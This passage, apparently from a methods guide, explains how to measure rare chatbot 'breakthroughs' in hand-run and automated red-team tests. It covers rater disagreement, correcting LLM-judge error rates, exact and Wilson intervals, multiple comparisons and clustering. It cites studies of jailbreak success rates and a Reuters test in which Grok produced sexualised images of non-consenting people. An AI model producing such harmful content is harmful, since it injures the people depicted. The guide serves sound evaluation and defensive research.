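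Random disagreements partly cancel out in an average over 280 replies, so the study can still support its finding of large differences between the website and the API. It is much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT gave harmful advice, because the assistants rarely agreed on which replies contained any.

Each assistant's strength scores correlated more closely with the GPT-5 grader's than with the other assistant's. This can happen if GPT-5 makes fewer random errors than the assistants do, since random errors in either set of scores weaken the correlation between them. The closer correlation does not show that GPT-5 applied the categories correctly.

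### When the ratio depends on the rater

In some studies, the choice of rater changes the size of the main finding. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the study of moderation across countries and languages, compared the Gemini and ChatGPT websites with their APIs. The team sent 100 statements and questions about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive topics through each route. They had planned to automate the website prompts but could not get their browser software to work, so a researcher entered those prompts by hand.

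For each statement, raters compared the two replies and decided whether one was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious. The table counts the statements for which they chose one route over the other:

| Rater | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, judging together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

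All three rows suggest that the websites were more restricted, as Lipphardt and colleagues conclude. But the ratio for ChatGPT is 1.4 to 1 when GPT-4o labels the replies and 15.6 to 1 when Claude labels the same replies.

The human labels provide very little evidence of a difference. If the two routes were equally restricted, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 4 would occur about 75 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 3 to 1 about 63 percent. Claude's counts are far too uneven to be due to chance, but they could reflect how Claude identifies moderation. For ChatGPT, Claude chose the same category as the researchers for only 14 percent of the statements, with a kappa of 0.04.

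Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier, a smaller program trained to label one reply at a time. It labelled more of ChatGPT's replies as moderated on the website than through the API (86 percent versus 26 percent), but fewer of Gemini's (78 percent versus 89 percent). Whether Gemini appears more moderated on the website or through the API therefore also depends on the rater.

The classifier was 98.7 percent accurate on its own test data, but its labels matched the researchers' on only about 60 percent of the replies in this study. The group had built it for their study of countries and languages, so the moderation rates in that study may also depend heavily on the rater.

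The two researchers discussed the replies and labelled them together, agreeing on a label for all but four statements. This shows that they could usually reach a decision, but not how often they would have agreed without talking to each other. To find that out, they would have had to label the replies separately before discussing them.

### How false positives swamp a rare outcome

A false positive is a reply that the rater labels a breakthrough even though it does not meet the definition. Suppose all 40 replies in the invented test are refusals, and the rater has a 5 percent chance of labelling each one a breakthrough. The rater would report 40 × 0.05 = 2 false breakthroughs on average, as many as the tester found. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least two is about 60 percent, and the chance of none is about 13 percent.

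The same error rate would matter much less if breakthroughs were common. With 20 real breakthroughs and 20 refusals, a rater who caught all the breakthroughs would also mislabel about one refusal, and so report 21 breakthroughs. With ten real breakthroughs in 1,000 replies, the same rater would report about 50 false ones as well, so roughly five in six reported breakthroughs would be wrong.

When the breakthrough rate is low, missed breakthroughs usually distort it less than false positives do. A rater who misses 10 percent of breakthroughs still reports nine out of every ten, but the number of false positives depends on the number of refusals, which is far larger.

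### Correcting a rate for the rater's errors

If the tester knows how often the rater makes each kind of mistake, they can use a formula to correct the overall breakthrough rate. Sensitivity is the share of real breakthroughs that the rater labels as breakthroughs, and specificity is the share of other replies that the rater labels as something else. A specificity of 0.97 means a false-positive rate of 3 percent.

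*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the two sources of positive labels:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which takes its name from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

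The tester in the invented example observed breakthroughs in 5 percent of trials. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 percent. In 1,000 replies, about 23 would be real breakthroughs. The rater would catch about 21 of them and wrongly label about 29 other replies as breakthroughs, so more than half of the 50 reported breakthroughs would be false.

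The answer changes a lot with small changes in specificity:

| Specificity (sensitivity 0.90) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |
| 0.94 | −1.2% |

A true rate cannot be negative. The last row means the rater would be expected to produce more false breakthroughs than the total observed, so either the specificity is wrong or the test had fewer errors than usual by chance.

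In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing this with a calibration set, a separate group of replies that people have already labelled. Suppose the rater wrongly flags three of 100 known refusals. The estimated specificity is 0.97, which means a false-positive rate of 3 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1 to 8.5 percent. Across that interval, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5 percent, and having only 40 trials adds more uncertainty.

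*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its results. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, close to the values in the invented example. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, drawing new error rates and a new sample of papers each time, and took their confidence interval from the spread of the results.

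The correction also assumes that the rater's error rates are the same on the calibration set and on everything the rater labels afterwards. It fails completely if the rater does no better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable with any weak rater, because the denominator is then close to zero.

In a test of 40 trials, having someone check the two claimed breakthroughs is more useful than correcting the rate, because the formula adjusts the total without showing which breakthroughs are real.

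### Language models as raters of safety

Researchers with thousands of replies often use a program or a language model to label them. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated raters on the same 1,040 replies to harmful requests, half from each of two older Llama models. The first author also labelled every reply and counted 48 successes, meaning cases in which the model had produced harmful content under the study's definition. The table shows the errors of four raters compared with those labels:

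| Rater | Successes missed, out of 48 | False successes added |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation labelled 58 replies as successes, or 5.6 percent of the total, close to the human figure of 4.6 percent. But only 13 of those 58 were also successes in the human labels. The false positives roughly offset the successes it missed, so the similar totals did not show that the individual labels were right.

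These errors also changed the comparison between the models:

| Rater | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher who used the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama-3 was safer than Llama-2, and one who used OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models would make OpenAI Moderation's results even worse, changing Llama-2's 3.5 percent to −4.8 percent and Llama-3's 7.7 percent to 14 percent. OpenAI Moderation is a weak rater, and no single false-positive rate fits both models because it wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies but only 11 of Llama-2's.

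The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. When GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3 percent if only scores of 5 did.

Of the eight raters, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. This suggests clear criteria help, although the instructions Wan and colleagues compared also differed in other ways. The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

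*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion with far more human labels. The researchers collected replies from four models under five ways of making harmful requests, and kept only those that an automated rater had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated raters were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

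The paper gives conflicting figures for the full set. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but says 78 percent were harmful. The counts fit its statement that replies became less common at each higher level of the scale. If the counts are right, 78 percent of the replies that the first rater flagged were false positives.

The study left out every reply that the first rater considered safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to label. It therefore tested automated raters on an unusually difficult set, and does not show that they are no better than a coin toss on ordinary replies. But a tester who looks closely only at claimed breakthroughs is working with a similar set.

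The study also found that false positives were especially common when a method produced many replies and kept the one a rater scored as most harmful. Each extra reply gives the rater another chance to overrate the harm, and an overrated reply is more likely to be kept. Someone who tries a chatbot hundreds of times by hand and reports only the most striking reply has the same problem.

### Three checks on one automated rater

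Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) used an automated rater more carefully in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots through the API. In each one, a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down the chatbot's suggestions to seek outside help. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, labelled about 41,000 replies using written definitions.

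The researchers checked Grok's codes in three ways:

1. A member of the team coded 100 replies without seeing Grok's codes or which chatbot had replied.
2. Grok coded 5,200 replies three times, to see whether it gave the same answers.
3. Three other models each coded 200 replies using the same instructions.

Nepal and colleagues analysed only categories where agreement between Grok and the human coder had a kappa above 0.60. They dropped the categories for the type of person or service a chatbot recommended (0.54) and whether it accepted the user's wish to talk to nobody else (0.28). The ten categories they kept had kappas from 0.68 to 0.88.

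The researchers also chose the 100 replies so that uncommon behaviours appeared often. This was sensible because a random sample might have contained only one or two examples of the rarest behaviour. The human coder also helped improve the definitions by noticing that some replies guessed at a reason for not seeking help instead of asking about it. The researchers then separated guessing from asking.

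The three checks can give different impressions of the same category. Grok judged three times whether the chatbot in each reply presented itself as the user's source of support, and its three answers matched for 89 percent of replies. But it found this behaviour in 35 percent of the 200 replies, while the other models found it in 28, 23 and 14.5 percent. (These percentages do not cover exactly the same replies, because two of the models returned some unreadable answers.) Another rater might have been consistent too and still reported less than half Grok's rate.

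High overall agreement can also hide errors in the replies that matter most. While the conversations were running, another model, Mistral Small, labelled whether each reply still recommended outside help. The simulated user kept refusing help until Mistral found no recommendation in a reply. Grok's labels later matched Mistral's for 98.6 percent of all replies, but Grok found a recommendation in 209 (11.4 percent) of the 1,831 replies with text that ended this part of a conversation. Nepal and colleagues tested the effect of these possible mistakes by adding one more refusal to each of those conversations. No chatbot's average changed by more than 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the main finding still held.

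The largest remaining weakness is that only one person coded the 100 replies. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how often two people would have agreed.

### The least a small study should do

A person testing by hand can't usually do all of these checks. The minimum is to have a second person label every claimed breakthrough and a sample of the other replies, without knowing the condition or the first rater's label.

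In the invented test, the second rater might as well read all 40 responses, which would probably take less than an hour. If the tester had mislabelled one breakthrough as a refusal, a random sample of ten of the 38 supposed refusals would have only a 26 percent chance of including it.

The tester could organise the check like this:

1. Label every reply and save the labels so that nobody can change them later.
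2. Copy each reply into a new file, removing the wording of the question, the trial number, the time and the original label.
3. Mix the claimed breakthroughs with the other replies in a random order. A rater who receives only the two claimed breakthroughs will guess what the tester thinks of them.
4. Give the second rater the written definition and the person's real name, and let them label the replies without discussion.
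5. Compare the labels and publish the four counts before trying to settle any disagreements.

The second rater does not need to see the question here, because the definition depends only on whether the reply gives the correct name. In a test of harmful advice, the rater may need the question to understand the reply. In a test of edited images, the rater would also need the final picture and any error message to confirm where the trial ended.

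If the second rater rejects one of the two breakthroughs, the tester should report that condition D produced one or two breakthroughs in ten trials, and show the disputed reply if privacy allows. The raters can discuss the reply or ask a third person to decide, but the tester should keep the original disagreement in the record.

A larger test can rely more on sampling. Suppose a tester has 400 replies and labels 20 as breakthroughs. The second rater could check those 20 and a random 60 of the other 380. If the tester had missed 19 breakthroughs, or 5 percent of the 380, the sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If the tester had missed just one, the sample would probably not include it.

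Two people who follow the same bad definition can agree on the wrong answer. To check for this, the tester can add a few replies whose correct labels are certain, such as a refusal that mentions somebody else's name and a long reply that gives the correct name only in its last sentence. If the second rater gets these wrong, the definition or the instructions need revising before anyone counts breakthroughs.

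## What a few trials can say about a rare outcome

Suppose a second rater confirms every label in the invented test, so wording D produced two breakthroughs in ten trials and the other three wordings produced none in 30. D's observed breakthrough rate is 20 percent, but its true rate could be much lower or higher, because ten trials are too few for a precise estimate.

### The binomial model

The binomial model gives the probability of each possible count. It assumes that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, that each trial either is or is not a breakthrough, that the breakthrough rate is the same in every trial, and that no trial affects another. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k breakthroughs in n trials is

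P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are breakthroughs. For two breakthroughs in ten trials, it is 45. If the true rate is 5 percent, the chance of exactly two breakthroughs is 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸, or about 7.5 percent.

| True rate | None in ten | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
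| 5% | 59.9% | 31.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 94.5% |

Two breakthroughs in ten trials fit a true rate of 20 percent well, but could plausibly occur at a rate of 5 percent. A product with a 5 percent rate would produce no breakthroughs in about 60 percent of ten-trial tests.

An example from medicine shows how much the number of trials matters. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* considers a hospital where two of 42 pneumonia patients died, a rate of 4.8 percent, when the expected rate was 2.06 percent. Under the binomial model, the chance of two or more deaths at the expected rate is 21.4 percent. An imaginary hospital with the same percentages and ten times as many patients would have 20 deaths out of 420, and the chance of at least that many at the expected rate is 0.057 percent.

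The invented test meets the first two assumptions, because the tester planned ten trials per wording and gave each reply one of two labels. The last two are doubtful, because all 40 trials shared an account and a session. The first calculations below assume that the trials were independent, and later ones show what happens if they were not.

### Exact and Wilson intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated studies. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that one particular interval contains the true rate.

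The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, follows directly from the binomial model. Its lower limit is the breakthrough rate at which ten trials would have a 2.5 percent chance of producing two or more breakthroughs, and its upper limit is the rate at which they would have the same chance of producing two or fewer. For condition D, these limits are 2.5 and 55.6 percent. The tester's data are therefore compatible with breakthrough rates from one in 40 trials to more than half.

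The usual textbook method is simpler. It takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

The method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. The Wilson interval, from 1927, also uses the normal distribution but calculates the standard error differently. It includes every true rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors of it, and works out the standard error from that true rate instead of from the observed share. With z = 1.96, the limits are

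(share + z²/2n ± z × √(share × (1 − share)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Exact | Wilson | Textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 55.6% | 5.7% to 51.0% | −4.8% to 44.8% |
| 2 of 40 | 0.6% to 16.9% | 1.4% to 16.5% | −1.8% to 11.8% |

The last row combines the four wordings, so it estimates how often the product names the person when a tester uses all four equally often, not the rate for wording D alone.

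### Why the textbook method fails for small counts

The textbook method gives wrong answers in this table. A rate cannot be negative, and ten refusals cannot prove that the rate is exactly zero. The second error arises because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed share, so the standard error is zero whenever the share is zero.

A tester can spot an impossible limit, but it is harder to see how often the interval misses the true rate. If the rate is 5 percent, about 60 percent of ten-trial tests will have no breakthroughs and produce an interval from 0 to 0 percent, which misses it. Across all possible counts, the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 40 percent of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 91 percent of the time and the exact interval 99 percent.

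The textbook 95 percent confidence interval can be unreliable for a rare outcome even after hundreds of trials. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5 percent. It does so 94.5 percent of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. Coverage drops because an interval based on a single occurrence just reaches 0.5 percent with 591 trials and falls just short with 592. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

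Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice when testing language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem because evaluations often have many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that specialised benchmarks now often have only tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent and simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four sample sizes. The textbook method's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

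The two papers don't conflict over benchmarks with thousands of questions, because Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook method works there. They don't say how large a sample the method needs, because that depends on the problem. Ten trials in a hand test are far too few for it to work when the outcome is rare.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap performs poorly with small samples. This method repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the averages vary. If all ten results are refusals, every new sample will contain only refusals, so the bootstrap would also give an interval from 0 to 0 percent.

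Some statisticians prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For a public claim about a product, a tester might still choose the exact interval, since its coverage never falls below 95 percent when the binomial assumptions hold. For condition D, the choice makes little difference, because the tester knows very little about the rate with either interval.

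### What ten refusals rule out

For wordings A, B and C, the tester wants to know how high the breakthrough rate could be. The lower limit is zero, so it makes sense to put the whole 5 percent error on the upper side. The upper limit is then the rate at which ten refusals in a row would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is about 26 percent. The table above gives 30.8 percent because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent on each side. The same formula works for other confidence levels, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for small medical trials. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99 percent upper limit of about 37 percent.

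For larger samples, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of the general equation gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This approximation gives 30 percent for ten trials, where the exact limit is 26 percent, and 10 percent for 30 trials, where the exact limit is 9.5 percent. For 100 trials the difference is negligible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the approximation to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a particular complication can say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 6 percent.

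A count of zero also depends on how well the researchers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. If a rater in a chatbot test missed half of all breakthroughs, the upper limit for wording A would rise from 26 to about 52 percent.

The Reuters test of Grok shows why a report of zero should include the number of trials. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama produced no images in response to the reporters' prompts. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, a syndicated copy of the story, does not give the number of prompts sent to these rivals. The upper limit for any one of them would be about 3 percent if Reuters sent it all 98 prompts, but 26 percent if Reuters sent it ten.

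### How many trials it takes to see one breakthrough

A tester can reverse the calculation to plan a test. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − p)

and rounds up. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin* used this formula to plan a trial of a treatment for acute bronchitis. The researchers expected adverse reactions in 6 percent of patients, and the formula gave 48.4 patients.

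| True rate | Chance of at least one in ten trials | Trials for an 80% chance | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Someone sending prompts by hand could manage 59 trials in a day or two, and 299 with a lot of patience. Ten trials are a reasonable way to look for behaviour that happens one time in five, but they will usually miss behaviour that happens one time in 20.

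The table lists how many trials will probably reveal a breakthrough, but measuring the breakthrough rate takes many more. If a tester runs 59 trials and sees one breakthrough, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 0.04 to 9 percent.

### Comparing wording D with the others

Fisher's exact test compares two conditions without relying on the normal approximation. It holds the total number of breakthroughs fixed and calculates how likely each possible split between the conditions would be if the conditions made no difference.

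To compare D with A, the tester has 20 trials and two breakthroughs. There are 190 ways to choose two trials out of 20, and in 45 of them both trials belong to D. If there is no real difference between D and A, the chance that both breakthroughs fall in D is therefore 45/190, or 23.7 percent, and the chance that both fall in A is the same. A two-sided test counts both results because they are equally uneven, which gives a p-value of 0.47. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference.

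The tester might instead combine A, B and C and compare D's two breakthroughs in ten trials with none in the other 30. There are 780 ways to choose two trials out of 40, and again 45 of them put both in D. The p-value is 45/780, or about 0.058, just above the common 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

### Choosing the condition after seeing the data

The figure of 0.058 is misleading because the tester had no reason to single out D before it produced the breakthroughs. If both had come from wording B, the tester would have compared B with A, C and D and got the same p-value. The chance that both breakthroughs fall in the same condition is 4 × 45/780, or about 0.23.

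You can also get this figure by starting with the first breakthrough. Nine of the remaining 39 trials use the same wording, so if wording has no effect, the chance that the second breakthrough also uses it is 9/39. The earlier calculation for randomised blocks gave 1 in 4 because it assumed that the breakthroughs came from different blocks, each with one trial of every wording. Chance alone would put both breakthroughs under the same wording almost a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that wording D matters.

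The problem grows with the number of wordings. Suppose a tester tries 20 wordings ten times each, and each has a true breakthrough rate of 5 percent. Any one wording has only an 8.6 percent chance of producing two or more breakthroughs, but there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. A report that described only that wording would show a breakthrough rate of at least 20 percent, which is at least four times the true rate.

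After seeing the results, a tester can also choose how to group the wordings and what to count. The tester might notice that C and D are both polite and compare them with the two blunt wordings, or decide that first names should count after all. Each additional comparison the tester could have chosen makes a small p-value more likely to arise by chance, even if the tester calculates only one.

If the tester had written down before the first trial that D was the wording of interest, and why, 0.058 would be the right p-value for that comparison. Otherwise, a simple correction is to multiply it by the number of conditions the tester could have picked, which again gives 0.23. Neither approach can separate the effect of D's wording from the effect of its position at the end of the test, because Fisher's test treats the trials as interchangeable.

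### How many trials a comparison needs

A large p-value does not show that two wordings have the same breakthrough rate. With ten trials of each wording, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05 when one wording has five breakthroughs and the other has none, but not when one has four and the other has none. If wording D had a true rate of 20 percent and wording A had a true rate of 5 percent, ten trials of each would produce a significant difference only about 2 percent of the time.

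The probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. With p̄ as the average of the two true rates, an approximate formula for the number of trials in each condition is

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 5 and 20 percent, the numerator is about (0.917 + 0.383)², or 1.69, and the denominator is 0.15², or 0.0225, which gives about 75 trials per condition. Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula assumes and would need nearly 90. The tester in the invented example would need at least 300 trials to give all four wordings 75 each, and even then the 80 percent chance of detection would apply only to a fourfold difference between one chosen pair.

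### The apparent fall in the Reuters counts

Reuters got sexualised images from Grok for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January 2026 and 29 of 43 in late January. These counts are large enough for an approximate test that compares two proportions. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The two shares are 81.8 and 67.4 percent, a difference of 14.4 percentage points.
2. Combining both batches gives 74 images from 98 prompts, or 75.5 percent.
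3. If both batches had the same true rate, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)), or 8.75 points.
4. The difference is 14.4/8.75, or about 1.64, standard errors. The two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

Two batches with the same true rate would differ by this much, in either direction, about one time in ten. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. The counts are compatible with a large improvement, but they do not establish that Grok became more restrictive. Reuters would have needed around 140 prompts in each batch to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall from 82 to 67 percent.

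The test accounts only for chance, so even a much smaller p-value would not have shown whether the cause was a change to Grok or a different mix of prompts.

The evidence that Grok was still often producing these images in late January, when given prompts like the reporters', is much stronger than the evidence that the rate had fallen. The Wilson interval for 29 of 43 is 53 to 80 percent.

### Stopping at the first breakthrough

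Many people who test chatbots informally keep trying until something surprising happens. This breaks the binomial model's assumption that the number of trials is fixed in advance.

Suppose that the true rate is 5 percent and each tester stops at the first breakthrough. The average wait is 20 trials. Someone who succeeds on trial n might report a rate of 1/n, which seems reasonable because it would be 5 percent after 20 trials. But 5 percent of testers succeed at once and report a rate of 100 percent, and 40 percent succeed within ten trials and report at least 10 percent. The average of all these reported rates is

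(p / (1 − p)) × ln(1/p) = (0.05 / 0.95) × 3.00 = 0.158

Testers would therefore report an average rate of about 16 percent, three times the true rate. If the true rate were 1 percent, they would report an average of 4.7 percent.

The exaggeration comes from giving every tester's percentage equal weight, however few trials it is based on. If 100 such testers pooled their records, they would have 100 breakthroughs in about 2,000 trials, which gives the correct rate of 5 percent. The pooled rate is correct only if testers who gave up without a breakthrough also contribute their trials.

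A single tester who stopped at the first breakthrough can still calculate an interval that accounts for the stopping rule. If the breakthrough came on the tenth trial, the lower limit is the per-trial success rate at which a tester would succeed within ten trials only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a tester would fail nine times in a row only 2.5 percent of the time. The resulting 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 34 percent.

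Choosing the number of trials beforehand and completing them all is simpler. A tester who wants to stop early could instead plan to stop at the second breakthrough and divide one by one less than the number of trials, which gives the correct rate on average. If the second breakthrough came on the tenth trial, the estimate would be 1/9, or about 11 percent, instead of 2/10, or 20 percent.

### Trials that resemble one another

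The binomial model also fails when trials come in groups that tend to give the same result. For example, if a company randomly assigns each browser session to one of two versions of its product, five trials in a session all test the same version. Statisticians call such likeness clustering, and often correct for it by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of trials in each group, such as a session, and r is the correlation within groups. If r is 0, two trials in the same group are no more alike than trials in different groups, and if r is 1, all trials in a group have the same result.

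If the tester ran the ten trials with wording D in two sessions of five, and the correlation was 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The ten trials would contain about as much information as 3.3 independent ones:

| Correlation within sessions | Ten trials are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 |

Using 3.3 trials in the Wilson formula, with the observed share still at 20 percent, gives an interval from about 3 to 69 percent. The correction also matters when the count is zero. With the same correlation, sixty refusals in 12 sessions of five would provide about as much information as 20 independent refusals, and the upper limit would rise from about 5 to 14 percent.

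A correlation of 0.5 may sound extreme, but Miller reports standard errors from Anthropic models that imply a similar value on one benchmark. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, RACE-H does the same with fewer questions per passage, and MGSM translates each mathematics question into several languages. The last column below comes from solving the formula for the correlation, treating the groups as equal in size:

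| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error compared with independent questions | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times as large | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times as large | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times as large | 0.1 |

DROP's 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Treating related results as independent can thus make a study look far more precise than it is, though these figures don't measure the correlation between chatbot trials in one session.

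Repeated attempts at the same question cause a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that a model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. It recommends treating repeated answers to one question as a cluster.

All 40 trials in the invented test used the same photograph, so they form a single cluster for any claim about photographs of private people in general. No formula can estimate from them how much results vary between photographs. Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If photographs varied in the same way, trying ten of them four times each would halve the variance (the square of the standard error) compared with trying each of the ten once. Using the 40 trials on 40 different photographs would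 cut it to a quarter.

Clustering harms a comparison less if every group contains every condition, as in the randomised blocks described earlier. Under Miller's formula for paired results, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable conditions halves the variance of their difference, compared with no correlation.

Clustering could also weaken the evidence for a fall in the Reuters test. According to NDTV, one reporter sent Grok at least two follow-ups about the same colleague's photograph. The story doesn't give the number of follow-ups among the 98 prompts. If each conversation contributed two prompts on average, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the effective sample size would be the number of prompts divided by 1.5. The difference would shrink from 1.64 to 1.34 standard errors, and the p-value would rise from 0.10 to about 0.18.

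The correction for clustering is unreliable with only a few groups. From two sessions, a tester can learn almost nothing about how alike the trials in a session are, so they have to guess the correlation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the textbook method still failed on small samples after this correction. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the groups achieved the right coverage at every sample size they tried. For someone testing by hand, running more sessions with fewer trials in each is usually easier than building such a model.

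### Adding what the tester already believed

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believes about the rate before the test. Updating the prior with the test data gives a posterior, which describes what the tester should believe afterwards. Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian 95 percent interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and the model.

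For a breakthrough rate, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It behaves like a record of earlier trials, with a standing for breakthroughs and b for other results. After x breakthroughs in n trials, the posterior is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

and its average is (a + x) / (a + b + n).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. For wording D, it gives a posterior of Beta(3, 9), whose average is 3/12, or 25 percent. A tester who knows that the product normally refuses such requests might instead choose the prior Beta(1, 19), with an average of 5 percent, or Beta(1, 99), with an average of 1 percent.

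| Prior | Average after 2 of 10 | 95% interval after 2 of 10 | Average after 0 of 10 | 95% upper limit after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), average 50% | 25% | 6% to 52% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Beta(1, 19), average 5% | 10% | 2% to 23% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 99), average 1% | 2.7% | 0.6% to 6.5% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The same ten trials can therefore lead to an estimate of 25 percent or 2.7 percent, depending on the prior. Beta(1, 99) counts for as much as 100 earlier trials, so it easily outweighs ten new ones. With 200 breakthroughs in 1,000 trials, the three estimates would be 20.1, 19.7 and 18.3 percent, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

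Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors to keep strong opinions out of their results, which is sensible for a new benchmark on which a model could plausibly get any score. For requests that a product normally refuses, a uniform prior is strange because it gives a 50 percent probability that the product complies more than half the time. Their main simulations also drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which favours a method that assumes one. In further simulations without this match, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the textbook method's intervals did.

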